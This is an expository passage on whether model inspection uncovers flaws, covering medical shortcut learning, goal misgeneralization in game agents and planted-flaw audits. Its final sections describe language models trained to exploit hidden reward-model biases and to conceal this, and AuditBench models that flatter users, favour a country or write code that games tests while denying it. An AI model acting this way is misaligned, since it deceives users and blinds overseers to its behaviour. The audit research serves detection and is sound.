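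Requiring positive and negative training images to come from the same hospitals and the same period is more useful than the more obvious requirement that the model ignore side markers. DeGrave tried to enforce the latter by cropping the images to their central 75 per cent and retraining, but performance on outside data did not improve, probably because many other cues also revealed the source. A network trained on images matched by hospital and period reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, while one trained on about 20 times as many images, from less closely matched sources, reached 0.70.

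DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model on outside data is not enough, because some unwanted cues also work at new hospitals. In both of their datasets, patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in COVID-positive images than in negative ones. Heat maps often highlighted the shoulders, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. A model could therefore use shoulder position and still do well on the outside data.

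Their evidence about patients' sex is weaker. In both datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and the same type of network could learn to tell men's X-rays from women's. The cue was therefore available, but heat maps did not clearly show that the models used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against inferring that a model uses a cue just because it is available, and recommends changing the cue or breaking its link with the diagnosis to see whether the predictions change.

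Methods that take less work could also have shown that something was wrong. DeGrave notes that another team showed models still performed well when they saw only the borders of the X-rays, with the lungs removed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests of the datasets themselves, with detectors for particular image properties. In a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative cases. The tests found no such difference in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Someone who read how the teams had assembled their data could also have objected before training.

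Behavioural testing has exposed similar flaws in other medical systems. DeGrave describes models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after they have found the problem. Researchers discovered this by comparing the models' performance on different groups of patients. In another case, researchers drew on patients' skin with violet surgical ink and showed that this changed the output of a skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe. They already suspected the ink, so they did not need a heat map, though one might have highlighted it.

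### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used additive models, again trained to predict death, to look for signs of doctors' habits in hospital records. They focused on sudden jumps in the curves. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. A patient's underlying risk probably changes gradually, so an abrupt change at a round number suggests that doctors start or stop a treatment there.

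In a made-up example, a blood test gives a value x, the risk of death without treatment is 2x per cent, and treatment holds the risk at 8 per cent whatever the value of x. Doctors should therefore treat everyone with x above 4. If they wait until x reaches 5, the recorded risk will climb to 10 per cent just below 5 and then drop to 8, and patients between 4 and 5 will face up to 2 percentage points of avoidable risk. If they start treatment at 3, the recorded risk will jump from 6 to 8 per cent, because treatment raises the risk for patients with x between 3 and 4.

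The researchers automated the search by comparing each learned curve f with a copy f̃ in which a straight slope replaces the jump. Their test statistic is

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

where X stands for the patients' measurements and Y for whether they died. A large T means that the curve with the jump fits the records better. A second test looks for curves that rise and then fall, which can happen when doctors follow a threshold only loosely.

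They applied the method to three sets of intensive care records, collected over three decades at one hospital. Over that time, sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, although one at 80 remained. But in all three datasets, patients with a blood sodium level above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, even though the higher level is more dangerous. The risk began to fall at 150, the same level at which treatment with water and electrolytes increased in the most recent records. For creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, risk was highest at moderately raised levels and fell at severe ones, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often.

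As in the pneumonia case, a model that helps to allocate care must not mistake the benefit of treatment for a low need for it. Lengerich and colleagues also conclude that the hospital should review its thresholds and consider treating some patients earlier. Inspecting the model thus led to a question about medical practice, which goes beyond any specification for a model. Data from other hospitals would not have exposed the sodium problem if doctors there followed the same threshold. A model trained on this hospital's oldest records would have made the right prediction about severe sodium cases decades later.

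The curves do not prove that earlier treatment would save lives. Patients on either side of a threshold may differ in unrecorded ways, and a treatment that helps severe cases may harm mild ones. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of treatment, can show whether it would. They also warn that some jumps may come from sparse data.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

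The pneumonia networks, the horse classifier and the first COVID-19 detectors are now old. Developers of medical image software often start with a *foundation model*, a network already trained on a large general collection, and adapt it to a specific task. A flaw in the foundation model can spread to every system that uses it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a flaw in PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They used it to build a COVID-19 detector with an overall accuracy of 88.6 per cent, averaged over positive and negative cases. But the detector misclassified 40 per cent of the COVID-negative X-rays from the more varied of their two sources. Using an attribution method, they found that PubMedCLIP treated two positive X-rays as similar because both had text on them. Comparing the detector's accuracy on the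 two sources also revealed the problem, but that comparison requires knowing which source each image came from.

Their other example was a simple factory inspection system that flags products unlike any in its training photographs. Attribution showed that it relied partly on fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smoothed out this detail, the share of defective products that the system missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. A test with photographs from another factory might not have predicted this increase if the developers had kept the old resizing method.

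More recent work has found similar problems in larger models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports a test of 20 models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more strongly by centre than by biological type. When the researchers deliberately linked the centre to the label in the training data, models with greater access to technical cues about the centre made more errors.

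Some cues are difficult for an inspector to describe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) discusses a comparison of heat maps from classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The maps for predicting the disease were similar to those for predicting a patient's sex or race, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers used demographic cues that people could not see. A hospital can forbid this once it knows, but a doctor looking at the highlighted area would see nothing wrong. The evidence is also indirect, since the disease and a person's sex might affect the same part of the brain.

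Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, turn such findings into training constraints. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they start from the fact that many models can do equally well on a task, and they treat a specification as an extra requirement that selects among them. In symbols, training should

minimise R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's weights, R for its error on the task, ω for how much it relies on a forbidden concept, and ε for how much reliance the developers will tolerate. On a collection of chest X-rays, they used a sparse autoencoder and an automatic procedure to identify spurious concepts, then trained the model not to rely on them. Accuracy reached its ceiling even for the group of patients on which the model did worst. This was in a setting where a spurious cue was linked to the label, so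 it does not show how often the procedure would find an unwanted cue that nobody expected, or whether a doctor would agree with its choices.

Detailed explanations of what happens inside these networks are still scarce. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that behavioural studies have documented shortcuts in medical AI well but have not established the mechanism. It reports no known earlier work that identified the internal circuit behind such a shortcut in a medical vision transformer, a common type of image network.

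### What published cases leave out

Researchers have little reason to publish an inspection that found nothing, so collections of published cases make inspection look more reliable than it is. The COVID-19 research is unusual in showing some failures. DeGrave found that several of the original teams had inspected their own models with heat maps and published the results for one to three X-rays, without noting any shortcuts. Their data had the same weakness as DeGrave's reconstruction, so they probably missed something. Those heat maps would have reassured readers at the time. The successful cases also include failures. The pneumonia team's rule-based system missed chest pain, and Lapuschkin's group overlooked the blue borders when reading the heat maps by hand.

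Caruana reports in his slides that problems like the asthma rule turn up every time his group applies readable models to a new dataset. In the interview *Opening the “Black Box”* (Sylvia, 2024), he estimated that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. That would be strong evidence for inspection, but it is one researcher's experience, and it comes without a count of the datasets examined or of how many suspected problems turned out to be real. Measuring how often inspectors find a flaw requires models with known flaws, so some researchers have planted them.

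Inspection also becomes harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 plots, too many to discuss one by one, so they examined its predictions for three patients instead. They could easily have missed terms that were important for other patients.

A surprising pattern may also be correct. In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits come in once or twice a week for dialysis and receive regular care there, so "correcting" the curve would have made the model worse.

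People can usually think of a reason for a strange curve, but the reason may be wrong. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed people's activity or insurance, but said overfitting or correlation with other inputs could also be the cause. The asthma explanation also began as the doctors' best guess about how they had treated those patients. For the sodium and creatinine curves, Lengerich and colleagues could at least check the hospital's treatment records, and they found that treatment increased at the levels where the risk fell.

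## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers often study wrong goals in simple video games, where it is easy to see where an agent is going and whether it should be going there. Several teams have looked inside agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal in new situations, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In most of these studies, researchers saw the wrong goal in the agent's behaviour before they identified it inside the agent, so the results aren't evidence that inspection can find an unwanted goal.

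### A coin that never moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and saws, and tries to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

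The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles on its way to the right-hand end, but it generally ran past the coin. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same. The researchers could discover this without looking inside the network because they had designed the test to separate the coin from the end of the level.

Agents collected the coin far more reliably when it had been moved in just 2 per cent of their training levels. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

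Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's goal was to run right or to run to the wall. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the network's *value function*, a second output that estimates future reward, was highest just before the wall. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Someone who read only the value function would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

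Langosco and colleagues also produced heat maps of what influenced the value function, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They concluded that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin, so the behavioural tests gave clearer evidence.

### What an earlier inspection missed

A year earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had inspected another CoinRun agent in detail in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They measured how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the value function, and grouped the results into a few features. They named each feature after the images that activated it most, such as coins, saws or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value function and enemies usually lowered it, as one would hope.

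These features helped explain the agent's mistakes. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so in one level the agent hit a saw that a passing enemy had briefly hidden. In another, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent when the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

Hilton and colleagues also used the features to predict failures. They edited the network's weights to remove its saw feature and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and the edit had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. When they instead made the saws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to saws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

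Hilton and colleagues did not report that the agent had the wrong goal. Yet this agent also runs past a coin that someone has moved, although the levels used to show this looked slightly different from its training levels. The researchers had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. They pointed out that if the value function should rise by 2 points there, it could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. This is the same ambiguity as in the pay example. But they raised it to explain why some values in their heat maps had an unexpected sign, and did not ask what the agent would do if the coin moved.

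The researchers might have found out whether the coin was guiding the agent by removing the coin feature, as they had removed the saw feature. If the agent had still finished its levels, the coin was probably not guiding it. A tester could have learned much the same by erasing the coin from the image, but either test would have required someone to question the coin's role first.

Hilton and colleagues also compared agents trained on different numbers of levels. With 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features to be interpretable, depending on the rater and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70 to 96 per cent. The team suspects that interpretable features tend to arise only when training is varied enough, though they call this highly unproven. If they are right, inspection will work worst on agents with narrow training data, which are also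 the agents most likely to learn a wrong goal.

### A maze network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agents sometimes went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose one of these networks to study in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* because they already knew it did this, so their inspection could explain the wrong goal but not discover it.

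The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, finding in each the square where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would choose the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, using the distance from the corner to the cheese and two measures of the distance from the square where the routes separate to the cheese. The agent's choice between the two goals therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

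Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, and in 11 of them the high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 grids, the researchers replaced them with the corresponding grids from another maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the crucial square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

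The researchers could often send the agent to a place they chose by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

The 11 grids correspond to the goal the designers intended. Mini and colleagues did not find a similar signal for the corner. An inspector who found these grids before anyone had moved the cheese might reasonably have concluded that the agent was looking for cheese, and approved it.

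### Agents whose rules people could read first

Inspection came first in a study of Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that receive a list of named objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these relations, and the researchers then copy its behaviour into a decision tree.

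The tree for Pong showed that the agent was positioning its paddle according to the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. A closer look at the game revealed that the computer opponent follows the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which might make the paddle a more reliable guide.

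The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. The readable agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary neural networks, even though these networks had seemed to attend to the right things, because heat maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball. After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play with or without a visible opponent.

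This is good evidence for inspection, because reading one agent led to a test that exposed the same weakness in others, as the asthma rule had done for the pneumonia networks. But the researchers had chosen which names and relations the tree could use, and nobody has such a list for most networks. They also took the objects' positions from the game's memory.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree as the agent instead of copying a network into a tree, because the copy may behave differently from the original. Gradient descent is hard to apply to a tree's yes-or-no questions. As Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the method keeps the questions strict when the tree makes a decision but uses an approximation when calculating how to improve them.

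The SYMPOL researchers trained a decision tree on a small grid world where the agent had to get around lava to reach a goal square. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved every training run. But when the researchers read it, they found that it did little more than avoid lava and keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall instead of looking for the goal.

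They confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, after which the agent got stuck. Ordinary neural networks failed in the same way. The researchers then trained a new tree on levels where the goal and the lava were placed at random. This tree recognised the goal, walked to it, and was still readable.

The discovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the grid world was designed to test for this kind of failure. The task description also mentioned a goal location, so a tester who read it would have had good reason to move the goal. Making an agent readable can also reduce its performance. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree's average score was −57, compared with 241 for an ordinary network, although both got the maximum score at balancing a pole on a cart.

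It is also doubtful that the grid-world agent had a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was turned upside down, the agent got stuck, which the paper classes as an ordinary failure to generalize. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and lost points, which the paper classes as goal misgeneralization. By this standard, the SYMPOL agent and the Pong agents without a visible opponent look more like cases of ordinary failure caused by a spurious cue. A stakeholder would want to know about either kind of failure, but these two cases don't show that an inspector can find a goal that an agent would pursue competently.

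### Predicting preferences from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict what an agent will pursue, without reading its network. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and trained some of them in a second stage with another object. In total, they trained 108 agents, each with a different training history. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

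Training did not specify which of two unfamiliar objects to choose, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second.

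The prediction method treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its features. It simulates training by raising the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. The values of *salient* features, which the network learns more readily, rise faster. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 5 and a shape gains four times as much value as a colour.

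| Value after training on | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, this agent values a black cross at 4 and a red ring at 1. The method converts the difference of 3 into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), so when the agent reaches one of the two objects, it will be the black cross about 95 per cent of the time. In the second stage, the value of the black cross has to rise by only 1, so the agent learns to value black much less than if it had started with that goal. It also continues to value red, which the second stage never rewarded.

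The full method has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to the behaviour of 298 agents, including some whose training mazes contained a distracting object. It made useful predictions about training histories left out of the fitting. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

A developer could use such a method to compare training plans before building the final agent, when there is nothing to inspect. However, it needs behavioural data from similar agents, and it can predict preferences only for the features on its list. This list contains colours and shapes but not positions, so it could not have predicted that an agent would run to the right-hand end of a level. The study used one type of network, one kind of maze and one random seed for each agent, so the preference for shape may not hold elsewhere. For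 example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

### Training that looks for exceptions

Another approach aims to prevent wrong goals without first identifying them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) begin with ordinary training, which maximises the average reward. If each coin earns a reward of 1 and the coin is away from the end in 2 per cent of training levels, an agent that always runs to the end averages about 0.98, while a perfect agent averages 1. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best average could therefore return either one. If the coin is elsewhere in 90 per cent of levels after release, the average for the agent that runs to the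 end falls to 0.1.

The alternative is to minimise the worst *regret*, which is the reward an agent fails to get in a level compared with the best possible agent:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The agent trains on levels chosen by an automatic opponent, which looks for those with the highest regret, meaning the largest gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. An agent that runs past the coin when it isn't in its usual place has a regret of 1 in those levels, so the opponent will keep choosing them until the agent learns to collect the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within 0.05 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average reward will be within 0.05 of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

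In practice, the methods only approximate this. The researchers tested them on three grid worlds and varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10 per cent, and in the third it worked once α reached about 1 per cent. In a game where the cheese was usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent. The strongest method worked in every game at every positive α they tested, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level.

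Without that program, the methods had to estimate regret from the best score seen so far. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, high scores were rare in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were unreliable and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels and that the agent can train in them. Someone therefore has to build a simulator in which the coin can move, but they don't need to suspect that the agent will ignore it. When the training levels included no unusual ones, the methods could succeed only by editing levels to create some. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes another fix. Its agent learned to collect moved coins by continuing to train in levels that contained them, without any reward information from those levels. This fix also requires someone to supply such levels.

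### Whether a correct reward leaves a requirement missing

The CoinRun reward was correct in every level, including levels where the coin had been moved, so it is debatable whether the agent's failure reveals anything stakeholders had left out.

On one view, the CoinRun agent's behavior was purely a failure of learning. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the specification, by which they mean mainly the reward or other feedback, is correct. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. An inspector who found "run right" inside the network would have found a violation of a known requirement, as the engineers did when their diesel controller failed to settle.

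On the other view, the training levels were part of the specification, and they did not determine the goal. Langosco and colleagues partly support both positions. They write that goal misgeneralization can happen when the reward is "perfectly specified", but also that their CoinRun levels underspecified the connection between what the agent sees and what earns reward. The code-checking system that Friedl and colleagues describe has the same problem, even though its training labels are always correct.

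The two views lead people to write down different things. For CoinRun, these might be:

- **If learning failed:** a test of the existing requirement, such as "with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent collects it in at least 95 per cent of levels".
- **If the data were incomplete:** a requirement for the training levels, such as "the coin is in a random reachable place in at least 2 per cent of levels".

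Based on Zave and Jackson's formula, a third option is to record the domain assumption that the coin is always at the right-hand end. If that stays true, the agent needs no correction. A designer who later wants to move the coin will at least know that the agent depends on the coin's position.

The second view fits CoinRun better, because no training level distinguished the two goals, but it doesn't fit every case. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in the short training games, but in longer games the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. The training data contained the information it needed, because it had sometimes been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found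 that agents learned wrong goals when up to several per cent of the training levels contradicted those goals. Even in these cases, Berry would count the acceptable score as part of the specification, and a score of 0.98 may be too lenient, since an agent can reach it while ignoring every moved coin.

CoinRun has a specification gap in the broad sense, but that does not mean a requirement was missing. One test is whether the written reward already determines the right behaviour in the new situation. In CoinRun it does, since the coin is worth 10 wherever it is. It does not for the agent trained on yellow diagonal lines, because the designers never said whether the colour or the shape mattered, which leaves open whether the agent should choose a yellow gem or a red line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the choice of the gem misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.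 An inspector who found that the network responded mainly to yellow would have good reason to ask the designers which feature they meant, and so would anyone who put the two objects in a maze and watched.

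## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

To measure how often inspection works, some researchers train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Since the researchers know what the flaw is, they can calculate a success rate. They can also compare inspection with behavioural testing by giving investigators different tools to use on the same model.

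The experiments on image classifiers date from 2020 to 2023, and the networks and explanation methods they tested are now old. The experiments are still useful because they tested human investigators, whereas the newer experiments on language models mostly use AI agents.

### Dogs in front of bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a spurious cue in a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They placed every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals, and it classified 97 per cent of them by background, labelling sky as bird and bamboo as dog. They then produced heat maps with 15 attribution methods and found that the maps highlighted the backgrounds.

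In a separate study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and heat maps from three of the methods, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on a spurious cue. Most people who saw the flawed model said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

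Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. In this task, people learned more from the model's predictions than from the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the subject matter, because many people can tell when a model has named the wrong breed of dog. Someone with no knowledge of X-rays could not check a diagnosis in the same way.

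The researchers also tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. Replacing the weights in the network's later layers with random numbers ruined its predictions, but several methods still produced almost the same maps. These included some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin's group used on the horse photographs. That group, however, also confirmed its finding by editing the images.

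### Cues that the reader does not know about

An inspector looking for an unwritten requirement usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In the training data for each flawed model, one cue always went with one answer. For example, the tag appeared on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

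To measure how much a model relied on the tag, they calculated

P(model answers "pre-puberty" with the tag added | it gave another answer without the tag)

A model counted as flawed if this probability was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for all of them. This simple behavioural test works on any model, but only someone who already suspects the tag would think to run it.

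When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it. They also highlighted it to some extent for sound models, which ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model relies on it. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no clear warning on X-rays without the tag. Their figures do show some difference, since maps from flawed and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods. But a developer with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

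They also tested a method that scores how strongly an answer depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", using example images the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, but the scores showed no problem when users tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The table shows the median ratings.

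| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Among people who had not been warned, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating in the middle of the scale would probably not stop a company from releasing the model. People who had been warned but saw only predictions still gave the flawed model a 4.

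*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective. Still, people may not use an explanation well even when it contains better information, as the testers who recommended the flawed dog classifier showed.

### Reconstructing a hidden trigger

A heat map can only highlight what is already in the image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why interpretability tools have found comparatively few bugs that nobody knew about. The paper tests tools that create images instead. Such a tool starts with an arbitrary picture and uses the network's weights to adjust it repeatedly, making the network more confident in a chosen answer. If the network has learned to call any picture with a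 fork in it a cicada, and "cicada" is the chosen answer, the adjusted picture may start to look like a fork.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers of this kind in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each trigger, they changed between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,500 of the training images or their labels. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face, which made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork. These were more realistic but less effective, and the fork made the network answer "cicada" only 30.8 per cent of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have revealed little about the flaws.

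The researchers first gave 16 attribution tools images that contained a pasted trigger. Most did not consistently locate it better than a simple program that outlines the edges of objects. They then tested nine image-creating methods on ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time, and none worked for triggers that were visual styles. The combination of all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

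A real search would be harder. The researchers pointed each tool at the wrong answer that the trigger produced, whereas a developer might have to check all 1,000 categories. Participants also had the correct trigger among their options. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which may make them easier to find than real flaws.

### A blind audit of a language model

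In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a flaw in a language model and described the search for it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements how to score the first one's answers. If the reward model has a bias, the language model may learn to exploit it. Real reward models have biases, but the researchers invented 52 new ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the language model on fictional documents describing the biases, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to reveal that it was doing so.

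The researchers held back the other five biases to find out what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it would have no reason to follow a bias it had only read about. If it followed these five too, it had probably learned the general aim of pleasing the reward model.

Four teams then looked for the hidden aim without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, and the team without that access did not. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but a simpler text search could have done the same job. Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor training data, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

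The comparison between teams shows that access helped, but it doesn't establish which kind of access mattered most. The training data included documents that explicitly described the biases, so a team could find the flaw by reading about it. The horse photographs with source tags had no such documents, and most real datasets don't have them either.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in a freely available model. Two behavioural methods that had occasionally produced hints in the original audit produced almost none in theirs. They also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents. One feature became active when the model followed any of several unrelated biases, such as adding a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimal places,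 recommending films or telling people to vote.

This suggested that the habits had a common source. But before the extra training, the same feature had responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so its meaning was not obvious. The researchers already knew about the biases when they found the feature, and say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know about them.

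Human audits are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't search for it again. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the challenge to an AI agent and reported that it succeeded 42 per cent of the time. The trade publication Techzine links this figure to a set-up that combined several agents' work. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the hypothesis. *When AI Snitches*, software vendor Maxim AI's summary of the work, reports that success depended on having either interpretability tools or a search by meaning. That fits the human audit, where a text search could have replaced the sparse autoencoders.

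### AuditBench

Because a single planted flaw may happen to suit a particular tool, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*, with 14 different hidden behaviours among them. For example, one model flatters its users, another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy, and another writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

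The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. They planted it with either example conversations in which the model behaved that way or 40,000 fictional documents that described a model doing so. Auditors found one form of concealment training harder to overcome than the other.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could converse with the model in every set-up, and it had one extra tool in all but the basic one. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of the 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 audits.

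Three behavioural tools let the agent ask the model to continue plain text, write the user's next message, or complete an answer whose first words the agent had chosen. In the assisted versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. The agent could also consult transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that puts models into a range of risky scenarios.

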